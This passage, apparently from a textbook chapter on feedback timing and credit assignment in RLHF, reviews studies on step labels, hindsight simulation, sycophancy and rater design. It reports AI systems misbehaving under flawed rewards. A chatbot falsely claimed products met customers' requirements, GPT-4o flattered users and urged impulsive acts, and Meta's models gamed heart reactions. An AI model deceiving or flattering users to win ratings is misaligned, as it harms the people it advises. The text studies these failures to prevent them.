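*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of delayed feedback in a small maze. A program stood in for the human observer and approved every move that brought the agent closer to the goal. Its signal came immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. An algorithm that attaches each signal to the current step is therefore wrong 70% of the time.

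The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN) that learned only from the maze's reward for reaching the goal. Adding the observer's signals to that reward helped when they were immediate. With the delay, the agent did about as well as one without any feedback. Arakawa and colleagues warn that treating feedback as instantaneous can make learning worse than no feedback, but the maze results they describe show only the loss of the benefit.

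Their own method, DQN-TAMER, learns to predict the maze's reward and the observer's signals separately, and splits each signal equally among the last three steps. This split didn't match the simulated observer's actual delays, yet DQN-TAMER learned better than the other methods, so a rough guess about the delay may be good enough. Poole and Lee caution that the simulated observer lacked the habits of real people, who lean toward praise and change their standards as the agent improves.

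### Labeling each step of a solution

Reaction time doesn't matter for written answers, because the text stays in place while the rater reads. But a single rating of a long answer doesn't show which sentence the rater was responding to. In a conversation, the rating may not even be about the message it follows.

Most research on matching feedback to parts of an output has been in mathematics, where a solution divides naturally into steps. Researchers compare outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final answer, with process supervision, which gives it on each step. The first thorough comparison was *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which used grade-school problems. Raters saw a model's solution next to a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as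 correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

The table shows how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. In each case, the model generated 96 solutions and a reward model helped choose one.

| Training | Wrong answer | Right answer, faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
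| Reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitating human solutions, then the same | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, then reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Without feedback on steps, the final answers were almost as good, but the reasoning was noticeably worse. In the first row, about one in eight correct answers (12.4%) rested on a mistake. The figures for reasoning are noisy, and this one ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on whether one rater or both had to see a mistake. The pattern is still plausible, because checking only the final answer can't detect a mistake that happens to lead to the right answer.

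More surprisingly, the last two rows show that once the model had imitated human solutions, a reward model trained on final answers worked as well as one trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of a reward model trained on final answers agreed more closely with the raters' step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They warn that this may be specific to their set of problems.

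About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the case for step labels with about 80 times as many of them. Paid labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. A reward model based on GPT-4 then learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single step with a low probability gives the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

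This reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when selecting from many GPT-4 solutions to each. A review from the same year, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), put the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, the reward model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

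That comparison was unfair because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller one in which both kinds of reward model were trained on the same solutions. Human labeling would have been too expensive, so the large reward model supplied the labels. Step labels produced better reward models with every amount of data. The advantage was small when there were few step labels and many outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference. None of these experiments trained the model that wrote the solutions, so they show that step labels help to pick good solutions but don't show whether they help a policy learn to write them.

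Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment. If 19 out of 20 attempts at a hard problem fail, learning that one more has failed provides very little information, while learning where its first mistake occurred provides new information each time.

### Marking passages in ordinary prose

Most answers don't come in numbered steps, but a rater can still mark the sentence or phrase that is wrong. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues for this kind of feedback.

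In the refund answer, the rater would mark the sentence with the 30-day limit and leave the other two unmarked. Developers can train a reward model to score individual sentences in the same way, and give the policy a reward at the end of each sentence. The sentences about the receipt and the card might then each receive +1, and the sentence about the limit −1.

Raters who mark passages can't mark something the model left out. They also have no single passage to mark when two sentences are each fine but contradict one another, or when the whole answer is too long. Developers who collect marked passages therefore still need a rating of the whole answer, or a rubric, to catch these faults.

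### Do people still need to label steps?

A program can now check the final result of many tasks. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards based on the final result are easy to obtain where a checker exists, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Step rewards do, but they are harder to collect. They are also easier to exploit because, according to *VeriGate* (2026), a learned reward model for steps is open to over-optimization, whereas a sound check of the answer is difficult to cheat.

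One way to save labor is to derive step labels from the final answers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) aims to replace expert labels because they are hard to collect in quantity. The usual technique is to stop a solution after some step, let the model finish it several times, and count the correct answers. If six of eight attempts succeed from step 3 and only one of eight from step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. The estimate can be wrong because a model sometimes recovers from a bad step or makes a mistake after a good one. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can still be worse than labels from people or an AI judge, although keeping only labels on which several sources agree makes them more reliable.

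Other researchers argue that outcome labels are enough. The survey describes PRIME, which needs no separate step labels because it derives a reward for each step from a model trained on outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TIPS, in which a language model reasons about a solution, labels every step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Only the last prediction earns a reward. The step labels still improve, because a model that checks the steps properly is more likely to predict the outcome correctly.

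This fits what Uesato and colleagues saw in 2022, but the paper states that it holds only if the validity of the steps determines the outcome. When a wrong method often gives the right answer, a model can earn the reward by approving faulty steps. A developer would also most want the steps checked in that situation.

The argument is even weaker outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step rewards has concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. A model that looks things up also has to draw conclusions that its sources support. If the shop's model retrieves the policy page and then writes "30 days", the sentence may follow logically from everything before it and still contradict the page. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), when an agent clicks through a website, it is often unclear whether a single action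 was correct until the result is known. That paper proposes that programs also check the steps, by testing whether each one produces the right type of output. Such a test needs no labels, but it would accept both "30 days" and "14 days", since both are lengths of time.

### Spreading one reward over the words

Developers who have only one score per answer can still divide it up, much as TAMER divides a button press. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the shares from the reward model itself. Most reward models are transformers, networks that compute attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to a calculation. Chan and colleagues read off the weights in the last layer at the moment the model produces its score, and rescale them so that the weights $\alpha_t$ of the answer's tokens add up to one. If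 the score is $r$, token $t$ receives

$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r$$

and the last token also receives the remaining $(1-\beta)\,r$. With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary RLHF, and with $\beta = 1$ the whole score is spread out. The reward model has already computed the weights, so the method costs almost nothing and needs no new labels.

Suppose the 30-day answer scores −2, and the attention weights add up to 0.1 for the sentence about the receipt, 0.8 for the limit and 0.1 for the card. With $\beta = 1$, the sentences receive −0.2, −1.6 and −0.2. The simplest form of reinforcement learning credits each word with the sum of the rewards from that point on. The sentence about the card is therefore credited with −0.2 instead of −2. The sentence about the receipt comes first and is still credited with the full −2, so dividing up the score helps it much less in this form of training.

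Chan and colleagues prove that the change doesn't alter which policy is best. The shares add up to the original score, so every complete answer has the same total reward as before. The change affects only how training reaches the best policy, and in three tests, one of them on dialogue, training was faster and more stable.

However, dividing the score by attention can reward errors, because every share has the same sign as the total. If an otherwise excellent answer scores +1 and the attention falls mostly on its one wrong number, that number gets most of the reward. The shares still add up to the total, so the goal of training doesn't change, but individual updates can push the model in the wrong direction.

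The later *GRAIL* (2026) instead computes a weight for each token from the gradients of the model being trained, for tasks where a program checks the answer. Like the attention method, it redistributes an existing judgment across the tokens, so it can't reveal an error that the judgment missed. A marked passage or a written comment can point out such an error, which is why self-distillation gets a more informative signal for each token when the comment is right.

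### Choosing what the rater should judge

Feedback on steps works best when a rater can judge a step alone. A line of arithmetic is right or wrong regardless of what follows, and so is a refund limit that the rater can compare with the policy page. In such cases, feedback on steps may take little extra effort. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an answer to check against, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its first mistake. A rater who has found the wrong number in the refund answer needs only a few more seconds to mark it, so it is worth asking them to.

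When a program can check the answer, an outcome label takes almost no human time, but each step label still needs a person. At an assumed five minutes per solution, labeling the steps in the 75,000 solutions of Lightman and colleagues would take 6,250 hours. Step labeling also needs careful raters. Lightman and colleagues admitted only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and Uesato and colleagues threw out about a fifth of their data, mostly because raters disagreed too often. Developers can reduce the number of labels they need by choosing which solutions to show raters. In a simulation by Lightman and colleagues, labels on wrong solutions that looked convincing were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on a random selection.

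That expense makes sense if the reasoning is part of the product. A tutoring program that reaches the right answer by a wrong method teaches the student that method, and checking the answer would never reveal the problem. For most other tasks with a reliable check, the evidence favors starting with feedback on outcomes and paying people to label only a sample of steps, to test whether the reasoning is sound.

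Some steps make sense only when raters can see what follows. An agent may open a strange page because the information it needs is there, and the bowling trainers were right to wait for the pins. Raters who have to label such actions one by one will punish unusual moves that would have worked. It is better to let them judge the whole attempt, or a stretch long enough to have a visible result. When an attempt has failed, they can often still find where it went wrong by looking for the first step that is incorrect or that the model would have to undo to succeed, as Uesato and colleagues instructed their raters to do.

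## Judging at once or after the outcome is known

The customer with the kettle liked the 30-day answer on the day of the chat and would have given it a thumbs-down on day 20, after the clerk refused the refund. Marking individual sentences wouldn't have helped on the first day, because the customer didn't yet know that any of them was wrong.

### How immediate ratings reward false hopes

The argument against immediate feedback is that the value of advice depends on its consequences. An answer about refunds, for example, helps if the customer gets the money back or avoids a purchase they would have regretted. A rater who judges the answer straight away has to predict these consequences, and the answer itself influences the prediction. An answer that makes the outcome look better therefore gets a higher rating, whether or not the outcome improves, and training makes such answers more common.

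Suppose a customer is considering buying a kettle as a present to give on day 20, and there is an even chance that the recipient wants it. A welcome kettle is worth $20 more to the customer than it costs, while an unwanted one that can't be returned loses them $30. A customer who believes the 30-day answer thinks they can return an unwanted kettle at no cost, so they expect to gain $10 on average and buy it. A customer who gets the 14-day answer expects to lose $5 on average and doesn't buy it. On the day of the chat, the 30-day answer therefore seems to be worth $10 and the 14-day answer nothing, but the 30-day answer actually costs the customer $5 on average. Immediate ratings rank the two answers in the wrong order, and a reward model trained on those ratings learns that order.

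Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference as two ways of valuing the same conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s, z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, including the shop's real refund limit, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U$ is the benefit the customer can expect, given the facts and what the customer will decide. In both formulas the answer can change the customer's decisions, as good advice should. In the foresight value the answer can also change $b$, the customer's beliefs about the facts, so a model can raise its rating just by making those beliefs more optimistic. The hindsight value replaces $b$ with $P$, an estimate of the facts that doesn't depend on the conversation.

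### Shopping, restaurants and courses

To test the argument, Liang and colleagues built three tasks in which a chatbot advises a customer on products, restaurants or online courses. The chatbot has a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Some entries in the table are "not specified", so the honest answer is sometimes that the information is missing.

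1. A simulated customer, played by Llama 3.1 70B, consults the chatbots of two stores and decides whether to buy one of the options or nothing.
2. For immediate feedback, the customer then says which store gave the better service. For hindsight feedback, the customer first learns the outcome, for example whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. The researchers train a smaller model, Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, on 10,000 of these choices, using PPO or DPO.

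The hindsight version is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Each customer's decision has a true utility, which measures how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

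With immediate feedback and PPO, Llama 2 reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating fell to 0.41, while true utility rose to 0.18. DPO on immediate feedback gave a somewhat better true utility than PPO, at −0.51. The model trained on immediate feedback had learned to say that products met the requirement when they didn't, or when the table didn't show whether they did. Ratings and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course tasks.

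The dishonesty extended beyond shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers to questions, Llama 3 scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback about shopping conversations, and 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback about them.

### What 200 people thought before and after

A simulated customer gave all the feedback in training, so Liang and colleagues tested two of the finished models on people. Both models were versions of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO. The researchers recruited 200 participants online and assigned each one a model and one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, received answers the model had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and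 buyers said whether they would keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome was known, people rated the two models about the same, so a developer who compared them by satisfaction at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Once the outcome was known, the rating of the model trained on immediate feedback dropped by more than a point, while the honest model's rating hardly changed.

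The immediate ratings also correlated with true utility for the model trained on hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the model trained on immediate feedback. So immediate ratings can be informative about an honest model but stop being informative once training has taught the model to exploit them.

The purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so no participant had to use a badly chosen television. Each case also depended on a fact that the outcome fully revealed. The results of advice about a career or an illness are rarely so clear, and Liang and colleagues expect such cases to need simulations that adapt to the situation. The models were small and already old by the end of 2026. A more capable model might start out more honest, but it might also be better at raising expectations.

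### Why a simulated outcome can be enough

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice for the sake of training would be unethical. RLHS avoids both problems by having a language model simulate the likely outcome. The simulation can be imperfect as long as the chatbot's words can't influence it. If the chatbot claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may buy it, but the claim doesn't alter the simulated television, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

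Liang and colleagues tested how good the simulator has to be by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with Llama 2 7B, the model they were training. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

A simulator with incorrect facts would still train the model to give wrong answers. If its simulated shops gave refunds for 30 days, a return on day 20 would succeed, and the simulator would reward the 30-day answer. The simulator therefore needs access to the policy page in the refund example and to the product table in the television example.

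The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. If it covers $N$ steps after the conversation, the difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible reward per step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation of the kettle purchase that stopped on day 10 would miss the refusal entirely.

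Hindsight about one choice doesn't show what the other choices would have brought. In one test, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement and had no way of knowing about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the customer learned everything about all the options. This deals with such omissions, but real customers seldom find out that much.

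### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

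Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and named new ways of using memory and fresher data as other possible contributors. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that reward caused.

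Before its release, the update scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a controlled comparison liked it. That comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of immediate judgment used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too good at winning approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they had no specific test for sycophancy to confirm it, and the company released the update based on the users' reactions.

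Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to holding back a model for behavior problems even when its user metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

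Users of other assistants also approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or values, or take over a personal decision. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers could see regret only when a user came back and expressed it in a chat, so they can't say how common it was.

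### Predicting hearts and thumbs

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) looked for an immediate signal that correlates with long-term satisfaction. They compared people's reactions on their first day with Meta's assistant to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days after starting. A 10-point rise in the share of replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

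Researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, which users give to only about one message in a thousand, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a model with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and one with three times that weight received 28% more. The replies became more bubbly, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Under stronger training, the model learned to finish with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This over-optimization shows why the correlation between hearts and users coming back is weak support for rewarding hearts. Satisfied users may both give hearts and come back, without an extra heart making anyone more satisfied.

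A later Meta project used reactions much more cautiously. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe models that play characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which the company improved over 15 versions. They trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, add a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. They decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

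- Users often give no reaction to a clarifying question and then a thumbs-up to the final answer. The prediction model therefore scores a long answer higher than a useful question, even if the question made the good answer possible. This is a credit assignment problem like the late button presses in Bowling.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a chat, where phrases like "have a good night" are common. A model can collect the reward for saying goodbye nicely.
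- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, for example between romantic role-play and making images. The prediction model can do well by recognizing the type of chat, which says nothing about which of two replies is better.
- The prediction model also picks up the user's mood from earlier messages and gives the latest reply credit or blame for it.

Only the first of these is strictly about timing, but all four come from treating a reaction at one moment as a judgment of one reply. Nie and colleagues kept trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores when choosing which sampled replies the model should imitate, so errors in those predictions affect training less. The goal throughout was engagement, which they measured in seven-day tests. A user's benefit over months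 could be quite different.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreeable answers among raters can become a strong one in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Suppose a customer asks, "I have 30 days to return this, right?" Let $p$ be the probability that the model agrees before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the customer. The best policy under the usual training objective then changes the probability of agreeing by

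$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

If the model initially agrees 30% of the time and the reward model scores agreement 1.1 higher than correction, training with $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 56%. Training with a lighter penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 79%. If the model almost never agrees initially, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and moderate training changes little. A model that consistently gives the correct refund limit is therefore less susceptible to this effect than one whose answers vary.

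The bias comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. In the simplest case, where the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the bias depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine such comparisons, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average is $(9 \times 0.405 - 4.595)/10 \approx -0.09$, so the reward model slightly favors correction. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

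Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Optimizing more strongly, by sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest score, increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the rest.

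They propose subtracting $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward for agreeing with a false belief whenever that amount is positive. In the refund example the penalty is 1.1, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 30%. They proved that this is the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement, but they haven't tested it in training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, and a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

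They also suspect, but haven't tested, that agreement gets more reward when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. Users who give a thumbs-up are always rating answers to their own questions. A separate rater with the policy page open doesn't start out with the mistaken belief about the 30 days.

Raters seem to have only a small general preference for agreement, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some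 of this preference is healthy, because users are often right. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or other people, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

These figures are compatible with the results on reward models. A preference that is small on average can still be strong for particular questions, and training amplifies it there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy unrelated to raters. Placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Waiting for outcomes would not remove that effect unless training also included such profiles.

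### The case for judging at once

Users learn the outcome late, and some never learn it. The customer with the kettle finds out on day 20 that the answer was wrong, but a customer who never tries to return anything doesn't find out. Those who come back to report are probably the angriest, and by the time they do, the developers may have replaced the model that gave the answer.

Outcomes also depend on luck, and people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In five classic studies, Baron and Hershey (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles together with the results. The students knew they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the reasoning from the result. They still rated the same decision higher when it had ended well. One of the original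 experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and found the effect again.

A rater who knows the outcome could mark down good advice that happened to turn out badly. Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and poor advice 50%. If a rater sees one outcome of each and picks the better one, choosing at random when they are equal, the rater will prefer the poor advice 40% of the time. An expert who judged the reasoning immediately and was right 80% of the time would provide much more accurate data than this rater, who is right 60% of the time.

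With enough comparisons, however, luck averages out. Good advice still wins 60% of the time, so a reward model will eventually learn to score it higher. More data doesn't correct for false hopes, because the same kind of answer raises expectations in every conversation. It instead reinforces the wrong ranking in a reward model trained on immediate ratings. Simulation has the further advantage that developers can simulate the same advice many times and average the results.

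Other causes of outcomes are harder to correct for than luck. Suppose the shop's model gives cautious answers mainly to customers with damaged goods, whose refunds often fail whatever the model says. Caution would then look harmful when judged by real outcomes. More data of the same kind won't fix this, but randomly assigning answers to similar customers would, if the shop can do so without knowingly giving anyone bad advice.

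Often the rater doesn't have to wait because the missing information already exists. Someone with the policy page can see on the first day that 30 is wrong, and a rater with the product table could have caught the false claims about televisions. Liang and colleagues compared customers who knew the outcome with customers who knew neither the outcome nor what was in the table. They didn't test immediate raters who could see the table, who might judge questions of fact just as well as raters with hindsight. Hindsight is more useful when nobody knows the answer yet, for example when the question is whether a study plan will suit a particular student.

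### Training on long-term results

Attempts to train directly on long-term satisfaction have mostly ended up using substitutes for it. Han and colleagues, for example, trained on hearts, and caution that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. Developers of recommendation systems have the same difficulty. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that data on whether users return is sparse and arrives late, and that any one recommendation only partly explains a return. The paper looks for behavior during a session that predicts a later return, even after allowing for other signals. How users engaged predicted this better than how much content they saw. The paper also uses production data to estimate how much further activity typically follows each action before the session ends, and uses such estimates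 to reward the action.

However, a return visit is a poor measure of good advice. A customer whose refund goes smoothly has no reason to ask again, while one who was given the wrong limit may come back several times. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They suggest asking volunteers days or weeks later about regret or progress toward their goals, first to evaluate models and later, if the answers prove valid, to train them. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. Each comforting reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and people rating a single reply would not see this effect.

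Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal. The easiest to obtain is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see another person's perspective. The hardest is a comparison of whole conversations after their results are known. In between is a prediction from a model trained on past conversations to estimate how a new one will end. If $V_t$ is the model's prediction after message $t$, developers can reward each message with the change $V_t - V_{t-1}$. Suppose the model predicts a 0.6 chance that a customer will get the refund they expect. The chatbot then gives the 30-day answer, which in past chats often led to a refusal, and the prediction drops to 0.2. The message gets a reward of −0.4 on the same day, without waiting for the clerk.

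These changes add up to the final prediction minus the first one, so the goal of training stays the same, as it does when a score is spread over words. Over-optimization remains a risk because the prediction can be wrong. Follow-up questions also raise privacy problems, and few people may answer them. Deciding what counts as a good life for somebody else is paternalistic, so Anderson and colleagues want users to choose the mode and be able to overrule it. They have proposed this method but have not yet trained a model with it.

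Following up a small sample is already practical. The shop could keep using thumbs-up ratings for tone and clarity, which customers can judge at once, and check a few hundred refund conversations a month against what happened at the counter. If approval rises but successful refunds don't, the shop should stop training on the ratings, because more training could make the model better at winning approval without helping more customers get refunds.

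## Collecting judgments from raters

The shop has to design the rating task whether raters judge answers immediately or after the outcome is known. It could ask them to tick "correct", give a score from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers. It also has to decide whether raters read old chats or hold new ones, how many minutes they get for each answer, and how to detect guessing.

### Marks, scores and comparisons

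Yes-or-no marks are quick to give and work well for a specific fault. For example, Nie and colleagues always asked Meta's annotators whether a reply refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock phrase. A yes-or-no mark for overall quality is less informative, because raters differ in how good a reply must be to get a yes. A rater who approves 95% of replies also gives little information about which ones are better.

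Scores allow finer distinctions, but raters use the scale differently. Comparisons avoid this problem because raters don't have to decide what a 4 means. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the difference between the two methods by having the same people use both. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brushwork and composition. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

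Scoring the paintings took about 7 hours in total, and comparing them in pairs took 108. Each comparison took about 42 seconds, not much longer than the 34 seconds for each score. The extra hours came mainly from the number of pairs. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and the experts judged half of them, which required 12 times as many judgments as scoring. They could probably have judged fewer, because when Zhao and colleagues used an AI model's choices as a stand-in, the ranking had nearly settled well before half the pairs were judged.

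The experts ranked the paintings more consistently when comparing them in pairs than when scoring them. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons, but on only 28.7% of the same pairs when Zhao and colleagues derived the choices from the scores. The advantage of comparisons was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, where the scoring guide left the most room for interpretation. Even with reference paintings for each level beside them, one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%. However, part of the advantage may come from familiarity, because the experts had already seen every painting when they began comparing.

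A developer with few hours available might do better to hire several people to give scores than one person to make comparisons. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts. Three experts' scores took about an hour and a half and reached 0.910. These figures are only roughly comparable, because each method was measured against its own five-expert ranking.

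Scores also show whether the better of two outputs is any good. Zhao and colleagues took the few paintings on whose scores the experts agreed most and used them as anchors. If $q$ is a painting's position on the scale that the comparisons produce, its final score is

$$1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are chosen to fit the anchors. Suppose comparisons put the 14-day refund answer 1.1 above the 30-day answer, and $a$ is 1. If raters agree that the 30-day answer deserves a 2, the 14-day answer gets a 3. If they agree on 1.2 for the 30-day answer, the 14-day answer gets only about 1.5, so the same preference now means that both answers are poor. With anchors, two different methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points. Without anchors they differed by 0.28.

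Scores and choices are not interchangeable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that psychologists have known since 1971 that people sometimes choose A over B yet give B the higher number. Comparisons are usually better for training a reward model because the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the order. A small sample of scores can then show whether the winning answers are good enough to use.

### Reading old chats or holding new ones

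Nie and colleagues collected judgments in two settings. In static annotation, the rater reads a finished conversation and judges the last reply. In interactive annotation, the rater chats with the model and judges each reply as it arrives.

Nie and colleagues' final reward model agreed with the annotators' choices on 74.6% of the static comparisons and 65.0% of the interactive ones, where guessing would give 50%. The two figures were measured on different kinds of data, so they don't show which kind trains a better model. Nie and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on interactive data to the way live conversations change from turn to turn. The annotators may also have been less consistent when they had to keep a conversation going while judging it. Or the live chats may have contained preferences the reward model hadn't yet learned, which would make them the more valuable data.

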